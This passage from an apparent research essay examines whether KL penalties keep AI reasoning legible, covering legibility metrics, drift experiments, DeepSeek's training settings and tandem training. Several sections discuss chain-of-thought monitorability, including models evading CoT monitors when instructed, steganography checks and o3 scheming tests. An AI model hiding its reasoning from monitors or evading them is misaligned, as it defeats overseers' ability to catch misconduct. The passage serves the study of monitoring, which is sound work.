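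The greatest uncertainty is whether leading developers apply a KL penalty to reasoning at all. UK AISI says that most open recipes, including those from DeepSeek and Kimi, have such a penalty or something close to it. That claim is too broad, because DeepSeek's penalty for mathematics is weak or absent and Kimi's earlier recipe uses a recent version of the policy as its reference. If the policy had already begun to describe its exploits, such a reference would soon describe them too.

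Companies with closed models rarely publish these details. UK AISI argues that a company that says it doesn't optimise the chain of thought should also disclose implicit pressures such as a KL penalty. Developers can miss even direct pressure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. A search for that kind of error wouldn't find a KL penalty, because the penalty acts on the reasoning without any grader reading it.

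## Does reasoning become unreadable when nothing anchors it?

If a KL penalty can make reasoning less truthful, developers need a good reason to keep it. The usual reason is that, without the penalty, a model trained only on its answers will drift into text that nobody can follow. Some researchers think this drift happens by default. Others have read hundreds of chains of thought from open-weight models and found ordinary, if hurried, human language. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the common measures of legibility detect different things.

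### Measuring legibility

Roytburg and colleagues test whether a weaker model can finish a problem when given progressively longer openings of the reasoning. Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's accuracy averaged over all the cut-off points. If the weaker model is right 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time after one, two, three and four quarters of the reasoning, the score is 50%. If its accuracy stays at 20% through the first three quarters and rises to 80% after the fourth, the score is 35%. A second score measures how evenly the weaker model's first correct answers are spread over the reasoning, so a model that states the answer in its first line scores poorly.

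They applied this to 84,396 chains of thought on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39), and controlling for length hardly changed this (−0.37). The ranking doesn't match the use of a KL penalty, since Kimi-K2-Thinking came first of the 12 models and Magistral-Small last, and the developers of both dropped the penalty. The models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of dropping it, but at least one model trained without the penalty wrote reasoning that much weaker models could use.

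Transfer utility depends on both the wording of the reasoning and its completeness. Magistral-Small's reasoning was among the shortest, and a weak reader can get stuck on a skipped step even if every sentence is plain English. The measure can also fail to flag text that models understand but people don't. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text until people could no longer read it, with little loss for other models reading it.

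A second method is to have a strong model rate the text, as Emmons and colleagues do on a scale from 0 to 4. A judge model detects gibberish immediately but may mistake difficult reasoning for unreadable reasoning. Jose (2025) used GPT-4o as the judge in a study of illegible reasoning, and later acknowledged that GPT-4o had marked some readable but demanding passages as illegible. Sullivan and Koller cite this study, as do Roytburg and colleagues.

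Counting tokens in a foreign script doesn't require a judge. If the question is in English and 50 of 10,000 reasoning tokens are Chinese characters, the share is 0.5%. But the count would miss a switch into Spanish, and would include a Chinese name that belongs in the problem. It also isn't clear that switching languages makes reasoning hard to follow. For example, one Chinese insertion in DeepSeek-V3.2's otherwise English reasoning was 至少, which means "at least" and fits the sentence. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, and doubt that mixing meets their definition of language drift.

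Word frequencies can reveal a private vocabulary. If a model uses a word thousands of times as often as it appears in ordinary web text, the word has probably taken on a special role. But the topic can also make a word frequent, as with "hypotenuse" in any set of geometry solutions. Comparing frequencies also won't detect common words whose meanings have changed, such as those in the normal-looking caption "Mike has a hat" from the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues.

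### Sullivan and Koller's experiment

Sullivan and Koller published the most direct test of training on answers alone in October 2026. They define language drift by comparing a model with the whole distribution of human text. Nobody can compute that distribution, so they measure legibility instead, using three small instruction-tuned models as readers. They accept that these readers have also drifted somewhat, but argue that three separately trained models are unlikely to have drifted in the same way, so the average of the three roughly represents ordinary usage.

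The researchers trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with responses limited to 256 tokens. After searching for good settings, they trained each model with five random seeds by DAPO and five by imitation, for 30 runs in total. Their appendix gives the learning rates, group sizes, temperatures and clipping limits for DAPO, but no KL coefficient. DAPO as published has no KL penalty, so the DAPO runs almost certainly had none. The researchers did not run a comparison with a penalty.

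The readers saw at most nine tenths of a chain of thought, and their guess counted if it matched the answer the model later submitted, even if that answer was wrong. The researchers also ran a self-legibility test, in which the readers were the four other runs of the same model trained with the same method.

In the table, a negative gap means the DAPO-trained reasoning was less legible than reasoning learned by imitation. The gaps compare versions with similar accuracy, while the accuracy figures are for the best version from each run. Accuracy before training counts a model's first or last answer, because the untrained models went on to generate more questions.

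| Starting model | Accuracy before training | After DAPO | After imitation | Gap, instruction-tuned readers | Gap, sister runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

Each gap is the area between two curves, so its sign is easier to interpret than its size. The DAPO-trained Llama and Gemma models were harder to follow than the imitation-trained ones, even for other runs of the same model trained the same way. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a developer couldn't rely on a second copy of a model, trained on the same data, to read the first one's reasoning. Qwen's DAPO runs, however, could follow one another's reasoning better than its imitation runs could. This fits the researchers' view that training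 mostly brought out behaviour Qwen already had, in which case all its runs would write in much the same way.

They also checked that the models were using what they wrote. Replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem greatly reduced the probability of the model's original answer, by roughly 0.6 for DAPO-trained Llama. The strange wording was therefore part of reasoning that helped determine the answer.

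Sullivan and Koller say the drift they saw falls well short of the illegible passages reported from frontier models. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. The DAPO-trained Llama called the $100 "the total cost of the dog", took off $30, and gave the cost of the grooming as $70. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the words refer to, which is possible, but a small model could also have simply confused the dog with the grooming. Either way, a person can follow the calculation. The paper's other examples are wordy, repetitive and sometimes wrong, but still in recognisable English.

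Some of the measured gap may have causes other than language. The readers' own training may well have included many worked solutions in the style of GSM8K, which would make the imitation-trained text more familiar to them. A chain of thought that reaches its final number later will also score worse, whatever its wording. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this in their own study by discarding openings that already contained the answer, and the ranking stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84. Sullivan and Koller don't report a similar check. Their experiment is decent evidence that unanchored training can make small models harder to follow than imitation does, but it doesn't show reasoning becoming unreadable.

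### OpenAI's o3 and its successors

The main example of really unreadable reasoning is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its chains of thought contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Isolated quotations prove little because they can be cherry-picked, but researchers who tested o3 for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) also counted words and found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The word was more common when o3 answered hard science questions than in the scheming tests, so the model probably didn't use such words mainly to hide misconduct.

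Later OpenAI models use some of this vocabulary. METR, an independent evaluator, found words like "marinade" and "illusions" in the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A passage from METR's GPT-5 evaluation, which Sullivan and Koller reproduce, includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" just before the model turns to its final code. Two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 have none of the odd words, though two are too few to show an improvement.

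The use of foreign script shows a clearer trend, and it is getting worse. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and that they appeared more often when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

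The loops probably have a separate cause. One of the researchers who studied o3's transcripts says that the repeated strings are almost absent from versions of o3 that had finished capabilities training but not safety training. OpenAI's safety training included imitation of example reasoning, so it acted directly on the chain of thought, and it apparently made the repetition worse. The earlier versions still used words in unusual senses, and new terms appeared and changed meaning during training. On this account, outcome rewards produced a dense private jargon, and the loops came later. Repetitions like "disclaim disclaim" are therefore poor evidence of how outcome rewards affect language, but the shifting vocabulary still needs an explanation.

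Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the KL settings of its models. OpenAI may have trained o3 with no penalty, with a weak one, or with one toward a reference model that already wrote oddly. So o3 shows that the reasoning of a leading production model can drift a long way, but we can't count it as a case of drift without a KL penalty.

### Newer system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic now report regularly on how far they can monitor reasoning, but mostly not on how readable it is. In OpenAI's standard tests, GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI says in its safety overview for the model that it has seen no sign of steganography, which is hiding one line of reasoning inside text about something else. The model could evade monitors when testers instructed it to, though OpenAI suspects this is largely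 limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which summarises the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the newer Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. They studied two proxies for monitorability, both of which they call imperfect. The first is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, since a model that can do so has less need to write down anything revealing. The second is controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining did better without written reasoning,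 while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase controllability.

A model could solve a problem without writing down the steps, or leave an incriminating step out of its reasoning, and still write flawless English. A loss of monitorability is therefore not evidence of language drift, and a KL penalty that kept the wording ordinary might do nothing to prevent that loss.

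Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. This is closer to drift and much milder than illegibility, and harder problems may simply require denser reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that testers found these next versions clearer communicators than past Fable and Mythos models. That finding may reflect only the replies that users see, which can be clear even when the reasoning is obscure. The system card for these versions has a section on chain-of-thought controllability, according to the outline in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but a controllability score would not show whether the reasoning is legible.

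### A fault that looked like drift

Until recently, the best evidence that unreadable reasoning was a general problem was Jose's study, in which several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, often wrote passages that the judge scored as illegible. Sullivan and Koller cite its finding that frontier reasoning models sometimes write illegible text. But researchers run open-weight models on rented servers, and the hosting company can configure a model badly.

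Another researcher re-ran the DeepSeek-R1 part of the study with Jose's code. The main change was switching the hosting provider from Targon to Novita. The re-run used 100 graduate-level science questions with the answer choices removed and three responses to each. GPT-4o judged illegibility, with higher scores meaning less readable text.

| | Targon (original) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
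| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the 300 new responses scored above 5 for illegibility. The model also became more accurate, and it improved most where the original reasoning had been unreadable. On questions where the original responses averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the re-run. This suggests that the original provider was at fault, because if the illegible text had been a powerful private notation, suppressing it should have made the model worse.

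Both providers seem to have served R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so rounding alone is an unlikely explanation, and nobody has identified the fault. DeepSeek's own service would have been the natural standard for comparison, but it no longer offers R1. In an early attempt with a third provider, Azure, many responses had no final answer, apparently because they reached the output limit while the model was still reasoning. Researchers who scored only the answers would also have attributed this failure to the model.

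Jose has accepted that poor hosting contaminated the results and that the paper doesn't support some of its conclusions. The correction covers only R1, and Jose thinks, without much confidence, that the results for Qwen depend less on the provider. On the accuracy figures, Jose fairly points out that illegible reasoning could still help a model more than no reasoning, even if legible reasoning would help it more. In the original study, cutting the illegible passages lowered accuracy considerably. If so, a monitor would face text that the model could use but the monitor couldn't, whatever had caused the illegibility.

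Anyone measuring drift should check that a hosted model reaches its expected accuracy before judging its prose. A sudden rise in gibberish together with a fall in accuracy suggests a fault in how the model is being run, because drift that training rewarded or tolerated should leave accuracy intact.

### Is drift the default?

The dispute is about whether the meanings of words will shift under outcome rewards unless a developer prevents it. Hardly anyone involved expects a model to invent a new language from nothing.

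Researchers who think reasoning becomes unreadable when nothing anchors it have their best evidence in o3 before its safety training, when its vocabulary changed as it learned to solve problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from an unrelated developer, also mixed languages in its reasoning. People's private notes can change in the same way, becoming so abbreviated over the years that a stranger can't follow them, even though the writer never meant to hide anything.

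On this view, clean reasoning is a reason to ask what the developer did to produce it. Claude used to be the standard example of a capable model that reasoned in tidy English. But Anthropic has said that it supervised Claude's reasoning directly until the Claude 4.5 models, and the Claude 4.5 models still learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. Redwood Research described a later accident that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward. Claude's tidy English therefore doesn't show that reasoning stays readable without training pressure on it, and the denser reasoning of Mythos 5 is roughly what one would expect if that pressure had weakened.

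The opposing view is that reasoning will stay readable without an anchor if it starts out readable. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model on examples of reasoning, often written by their previous model. If those examples are clear, training on answers should change the wording little. This is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to settle near where it started. The best evidence for this view is that people who have read a great deal of reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi report nothing as strange as o3's, although some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. These readers suspect that OpenAI used o3's reasoning to train its successors. If that is right, the odd words in GPT-5's reasoning came from o3 and shouldn't count as a second case, but OpenAI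 hasn't confirmed it.

DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes reasons in a shorthand that seems to imitate how people write when they are thinking quickly. On long puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its sentences lose their verbs and "Dog" becomes "Dg". Its training penalised length, but saving tokens doesn't seem to explain the shorthand. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 with the words written out. In another example, the model wrote 也不知到 where it needed 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters are both pronounced dào, so a person typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the slip from human text.

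This is good evidence against the idea that models compress their reasoning into an efficient private code. It is much weaker evidence about drift, because wording that doesn't affect the reward can change without becoming more efficient. For example, o3 wrote "disclaim" twice in a row, which didn't shorten its reasoning.

Each side can also explain away most of the other's evidence. Clear reasoning may come from training that a company hasn't disclosed, and strange reasoning may come from a bad start or a bug. The first explanation is weakened by the fact that OpenAI trained o3's reasoning directly during safety training and the text became more repetitive. Pressure on the chain of thought doesn't reliably clean it up, so clean text is an uncertain sign of pressure. The second explanation doesn't easily account for Llama and Gemma in Sullivan and Koller's experiment, which began from ordinary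 pretrained models and still became harder to follow than their imitation-trained counterparts. On balance, some drift in wording looks likely when a model has to learn something new, but there is rather little support for a general slide into gibberish now that the R1 result no longer offers much evidence for it.

A documented training run could change minds on either side if it trained the model for a long time on problems that the starting model can't solve, with no KL penalty, no reward term based on length or language, and no grader that reads the reasoning. If the words kept their usual meanings throughout, that would be strong evidence against drift as the default. If their meanings shifted steadily from a clear starting point, that would show that a clear start isn't enough to keep reasoning readable. The published recipes come close, but DAPO penalises length and DeepSeek-V3.2 rewards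 consistent language. OpenAI's o3 might be an example of drift from a clear start, but the company hasn't said what reasoning the model learned from before its reinforcement learning began.

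## Does the penalty keep reasoning readable at the strengths used?

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the usual example of unreadable reasoning, with a KL penalty. This is evidence against the claim that the penalty keeps reasoning readable, and also against the claim that it stops a model from learning to reason at length. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "however" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

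DeepSeek put the k3 estimator in the loss, with β at 0.001, and reset the reference every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it used 26 references, and only the first was the pretrained model. During the last 400 steps, the penalty applied only to changes since step 10,000.

### What 26 windows permit

The formula for the optimal policy implies that 26 windows at β = 0.001 allow as much movement as one window at about 0.00004. Suppose the pretrained model garbles its reasoning once in 1,000 responses, and training can change only how often it does so. Garbled reasoning would become as common as clear reasoning within one window if it led to the right answer about 69 more times per 10,000 attempts than clear reasoning did. Over 26 windows, about three more times would be enough.

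That calculation puts the penalty in the reward and assumes every window reaches its optimum. DeepSeek put the penalty in the loss, so it helps to look at a single token as well. Suppose a strange token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.5 over the whole run, growing steadily by 39% per window. With a fixed reference model, k3's multiplier would approach 1, and the pull against the token would approach 0.001. With the resets, the multiplier reaches only 0.28 before it drops back to zero, so the pull never exceeds 0.00028.

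Both pulls are tiny compared with the advantages that GRPO assigns, such as +1.73 for right responses and −0.58 for wrong ones when 4 of 16 are right. To overcome even the fixed reference's pull, responses containing the strange token need an average advantage just above 0.001, which they would have if they were right 25.05% of the time instead of 25%. With this estimator, then, the small β weakened the penalty more than the resets did. A fixed reference would have kept pulling on the token after the reward stopped favouring it, but only slightly at this strength.

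Clipping was also loose, at least in the later R1. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping limit so that a token's probability could grow elevenfold on one batch of samples before the incentive to raise it disappeared. At that limit, the strange token could go from 0.0001 to 0.5 in four batches, compared with 47 batches at the common limit of 20%. DeepSeek reports that a lower limit removed the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance.

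### Why DeepSeek loosened the penalty

DeepSeek says it reset the reference model because the run was long. Over thousands of steps the policy can move far from the initial one, and updating the reference was a compromise between room to explore and stable training.

DeepSeek put the penalty in the loss because it thought that a penalty summed in the reward might discourage long reasoning. Both decisions gave the policy more freedom to change, and DeepSeek doesn't discuss how either would affect readability.

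### A reference model that mixes languages

DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero mixed languages because its starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned mostly from Chinese and English text. That model was also R1-Zero's first reference model. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counted switches between the two languages in solutions to 500 mathematics problems posed in Chinese.

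| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (pretrained) | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (instruction-tuned) | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

The pretrained model switched languages far more than the instruction-tuned one. That suggests a penalty toward the instruction-tuned model would have discouraged mixing more strongly, although Li and colleagues discount the pretrained model's figures because its output often rambled off topic.

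The R1-Zero figures conflict with DeepSeek's description of the model. R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1, and never on English versions of the problems. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token. If a model has a 1% chance of switching at each of 100 sentence openings, random sampling produces at least one switch in 63% of responses, while taking the most probable token produces none. They also reached the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, so a fault like the one that garbled R1 elsewhere is possible. The ranking also depends on the measure. R1-Zero switched rarely but stayed in the other language for longer, so more of its tokens than of R1's were in the wrong language.

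A bilingual reference model can explain R1-Zero's mixing of languages, but not the rest of its poor readability. Incomplete training may explain some of the rest. The guarantee for equally rewarded responses holds only at the optimum, and R1-Zero was still improving late in its run. Its accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. Each time the reference model was reset before then, it became a copy of a policy that had not finished training.

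The small β alone would be enough to explain why the penalty didn't keep R1-Zero's reasoning readable. But DeepSeek reports no version trained without the penalty, so the penalty may still have helped somewhat.

### A reward for keeping to one language

For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek kept β at 0.001 and the resets at every 400 steps. What changed was the starting point and the reward. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples built from R1-Zero's correct and readable responses. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten these in a conversational style, with the reasoning translated into the language of the question. DeepSeek then added a reward for language consistency:

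language reward = words in the target language / all words

If the question is in English and 20 of the 1,000 words of reasoning are Chinese, this reward is 0.98. GRPO can magnify this small deduction because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Suppose all 16 responses are right, eight are entirely in English and eight are 2% Chinese. The standard deviation is then 0.01, so the English responses get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. In a group where only four responses are right, the same 2% lowers a response's advantage by about 0.05. Even that is almost 50 times the strongest pull k3 can exert on a token at β = 0.001. This probably explains why the reward had a visible effect when the penalty had not.

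DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Adding the reward left accuracy about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on coding. DeepSeek doesn't give the KL setting for these runs, so it's unclear whether consistency deteriorated despite a KL penalty or without one.

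This test is weak evidence that readable reasoning generally reduces accuracy, since the loss was slight and appeared on one of two benchmarks. Later papers often cite it for that claim, and Sullivan and Koller suggest that their theorem about language drift and reward may explain the loss. If anything, R1's own development is evidence against a general trade-off. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% after the fine-tuning on readable examples, recovered to 74.0% after reinforcement learning with the language reward, and ended at 79.8%. The more readable model was therefore at least as accurate in the end, though the comparison isn't clean because R1 had more stages of training than R1-Zero.

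The reward did not eliminate language mixing. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) still found it in R1, particularly when the question was in French or Hindi. The reward also does not check whether the text makes sense, so a string of unrelated English words would get full marks.

### Does mixing languages make a model more accurate?

If mixed-language reasoning is right more often, it earns more reward, and a small penalty can't prevent it. Li and colleagues tested whether it is right more often using QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that switched languages in 77% of its solutions to Chinese problems. When they blocked English words so that the model had to reason in Chinese, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points.

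If a policy could change only how often it mixes languages, and mixing raised its accuracy by 5.6 points, the optimal odds of mixing would grow by a factor of 16 at β = 0.02 and about 10^24 at β = 0.001. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this process in practice. Mixing increased across successive versions of a small model during reinforcement learning. Mixed responses also scored better than single-language responses to the same question, so GRPO reinforced them.

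Other results go the opposite way. On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same QwQ model did better when restricted to Chinese. Logic-RL, an earlier study mentioned by both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, found that responses without language mixing were more accurate on logic puzzles.

Blocking words in a finished model is a harsh test. A model that has learned to write "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence has to find a substitute it has rarely used, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may lower accuracy. A model trained from the start to keep to one language doesn't have that problem. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter test is closer to this, and performance in mathematics didn't drop.

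The accuracy lost by keeping reasoning readable also depends on the language. Wang and colleagues gave three models puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and restricted the writing system the models could reason in. For Hindi questions, requiring the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions also improved when the models reasoned in Latin letters or Chinese characters. For English, French and Chinese questions, reasoning in the question's own script worked about as well as unrestricted reasoning, though the French result is less informative because the model could still slip into English. Someone who asks in English and wants to read English reasoning would therefore give up little accuracy, while a Hindi speaker who wants to read Hindi reasoning might give up a lot.

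### Sharing the writing with a weaker model

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) let the reference model write part of the text during training. They start with two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and train one, the senior, while the other, the junior, stays frozen.

The two models write each response together. At the start of each word, the software flips a coin to choose which model writes it. Long formulas contain few word boundaries, so the software also flips the coin after 32 tokens without a boundary. A program checks the final answer, and GRPO updates the senior using only the tokens the senior wrote. If the senior adopts a notation that the junior can't continue, their joint answers will be wrong more often.

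The researchers chose words as the unit because, if control could change hands only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep control by never ending a sentence.

They used tandem training on about 40,000 competition problems and compared the resulting model with one trained with ordinary GRPO. The two models were about equally accurate working alone. When each alternated with the junior, one paragraph-length step at a time, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo accuracy and the GRPO-trained model kept 94.3%.

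Tandem training also kept the model's vocabulary closer to the junior's. Of the tokens whose frequency GRPO had changed most, 91% moved back toward the junior's frequency under tandem training. This is partly due to chance, since most tokens selected for changing the most in one run will have changed less in any other. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.60 between the change in a token's frequency under GRPO and the difference between its frequencies under tandem training and GRPO. But two unrelated runs with similar drift would give about −0.7, because GRPO's frequencies enter both quantities with opposite signs.

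The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the whole vocabularies, is better evidence. It was 37% lower with tandem training. Neither model was drifting into gibberish, and the tokens they overused were fairly harmless. GRPO mostly overused headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, and tandem training overused phrases that connect one step to the next.

### Runs that differ only in β

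Jiao and colleagues also ran the comparison that DeepSeek's reports lack, training the same model on the same data with a KL penalty toward the junior, a fixed, instruction-tuned model, at β = 0.001 and β = 0.1. They measured legibility by how unlikely each token of the reasoning was under the junior, on average. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems with at least one right answer in four attempts, averaged over four sets of competition and university-level problems.

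| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy alternating with the junior | Junior's surprise per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best version (step 200) | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 120 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

At β = 0.001, DeepSeek's setting, the penalty made no measurable difference to legibility or accuracy. At β = 0.1, the reasoning became more predictable to the junior, but accuracy fell by more than five points. Stopping ordinary GRPO at step 120 gave the same legibility with a smaller drop in accuracy. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about two points, so it is uncertain which method preserves more accuracy, but these results give no evidence that a strong penalty is better than training for less time.

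The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether the ordinary GRPO run had a KL term. It describes tandem training as using the same KL term as GRPO, but it gives no coefficient in its list of settings and treats KL-regularised GRPO as a separate condition. The most natural reading is that ordinary GRPO had no penalty. If it had one at the software's default of 0.001, the first and third rows describe the same recipe, and the small differences between them are noise. The comparison that matters would then be between coefficients of 0.001 and 0.1, and the result would look the same.

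The experiment provides only limited evidence about readability. The penalty directly reduces something close to the junior's surprise, because average surprise equals the KL divergence from the junior plus the randomness of the senior's own choices. Lower surprise at β = 0.1 is therefore almost guaranteed if the penalty works at all, and no human read the reasoning. Surprise also varied very little between runs. A surprise of 0.129 nats means that the junior typically gave each token a probability of about 88%, and 0.114 means about 89%. None of the runs produced unreadable text, so they could not test whether a penalty prevents it.

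Text that has broken down scores far worse. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions by searching, counts an output as degraded if its perplexity exceeds 50, which corresponds to 3.9 nats per token. In one version of the training, 7.3% of outputs met this criterion. The researchers noticed that GRPO was penalising correct intermediate steps in responses that ended in a wrong answer, and they eliminated the degraded outputs by rebalancing the advantages. Some breakdowns in language may therefore come from how GRPO assigns advantages, and a developer could fix those without strengthening the KL penalty.

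The runs by Jiao and colleagues were also short. Their best GRPO model came from step 200, earlier than R1-Zero's first reset. They also used k3 in the loss, which caps the pull toward the reference model on tokens that are very unlikely under it. A penalty of the same nominal strength in the reward might have behaved differently.

### The experiment that is still needed

Most tests of β have another purpose. *iGRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, tries β at zero and at several small values to see how tightly training should hold the policy. The developers of TMAX compared runs for stability and reward, and the UK AI Security Institute's matched runs at zero and 0.02 measured faithfulness. To find out whether a penalty keeps reasoning readable, researchers would have to vary four things:

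- the strength of the penalty, for example β at 0, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.1
- whether the reference model stays fixed or resets every few hundred steps
- whether the first reference model is pretrained or instruction-tuned
- the length of training, with measurements throughout

With one starting policy, the first three make 13 conditions, because the choice of reference model doesn't matter when β is zero. Repeating each condition five times would take 65 runs. Jiao and colleagues needed 7.8 hours to reach their best GRPO model, so 65 runs of that length would take about three weeks in sequence. For a useful test, each run would have to be much longer, because the penalty has nothing to prevent unless the reasoning becomes hard to read at β = 0.

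The researchers would also need to compare models at equal accuracy, since a strong penalty can keep text readable just by slowing learning. The readers should include people, and models unrelated to the reference, so that the test doesn't reward similarity to it. Language switching should have its own score. If switching persisted with a pretrained bilingual reference but disappeared with an instruction-tuned one at the same β, the choice of reference would be the cause. If reasoning stayed clear with a fixed reference but decayed with a moving one, the cause would be the resets. If the penalty made a difference only at β = 0.1, and accuracy fell whenever it did, the penalties developers use would be too weak to protect readability.

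## Does the reference model supervise reasoning or only style?

If a developer set β high enough for the penalty to shape a model's reasoning, the penalty might act as weak process supervision, discouraging bad steps as well as odd wording. Or it might only keep the wording ordinary, without improving the steps.

The argument for process supervision is that the penalty gives a number for every token, while an outcome reward gives only one for a response of 10,000 tokens. The reference model has also learned from a lot of mathematics. After "7 × 8 =" it gives nearly all its probability to 56, so a policy that drifts toward writing 54 incurs a large penalty at the token where it goes wrong. If most bad steps are unlikely under the reference model, penalising unlikely steps will discourage most bad ones without anyone having to label them.

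The argument that the reference model supervises only style is that the penalty measures how typical a step is. Typical steps are often valid, but common mistakes are typical too. The penalty also doesn't measure whether the model used a step to reach its answer. And it registers only the policy's changes from the reference model. The two are identical when training begins, so the penalty is then zero on every mistake the model already makes.

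### Three steps and their penalties

Take the equation √(x + 9) = x + 3, whose only real solution is x = 0. Three responses all give that answer, so they earn the same outcome reward, but each contains a different kind of step:

- **A fluent false step.** "Squaring both sides gives x + 9 = x² + 9." The right-hand side should be x² + 6x + 9. The false equation has the solutions 0 and 1, the model finds that 1 fails in the original equation, and 0 is left.
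- **A terse correct step.** "sq: x(x+5)=0, −5 ✗". This is right, since −5 would make the left side 2 and the right side −2.
- **An unused derivation.** "Squaring both sides gives x + 9 = x² + 6x + 9, so x² + 5x = 0." The algebra is correct, but the model had settled on 0 from the start and would have submitted it whatever it wrote here.

The probabilities below are illustrative, and each is for the whole step given the text before it.

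| Step | Valid? | Used? | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent false step | No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| Terse correct step | Yes | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| Unused derivation | Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

With this reference model, the penalty supervises style, since the only step that is both valid and used receives about 20 times the penalty of the others.

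A better reference model would change part of the table. If it made the algebra mistake only once in 1,000 times, the log-ratio for the false step would rise to 5.7. If it had also been trained on mathematicians' rough notes and gave the terse step a probability of 0.03, that step's log-ratio would fall to 2.3. The penalty would then be much more like process supervision. But no improvement in the reference model would help the penalty detect the unused derivation, because the reference model would give its words the same probability whether or not the trained model relied on them.

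### A stronger model as the reference

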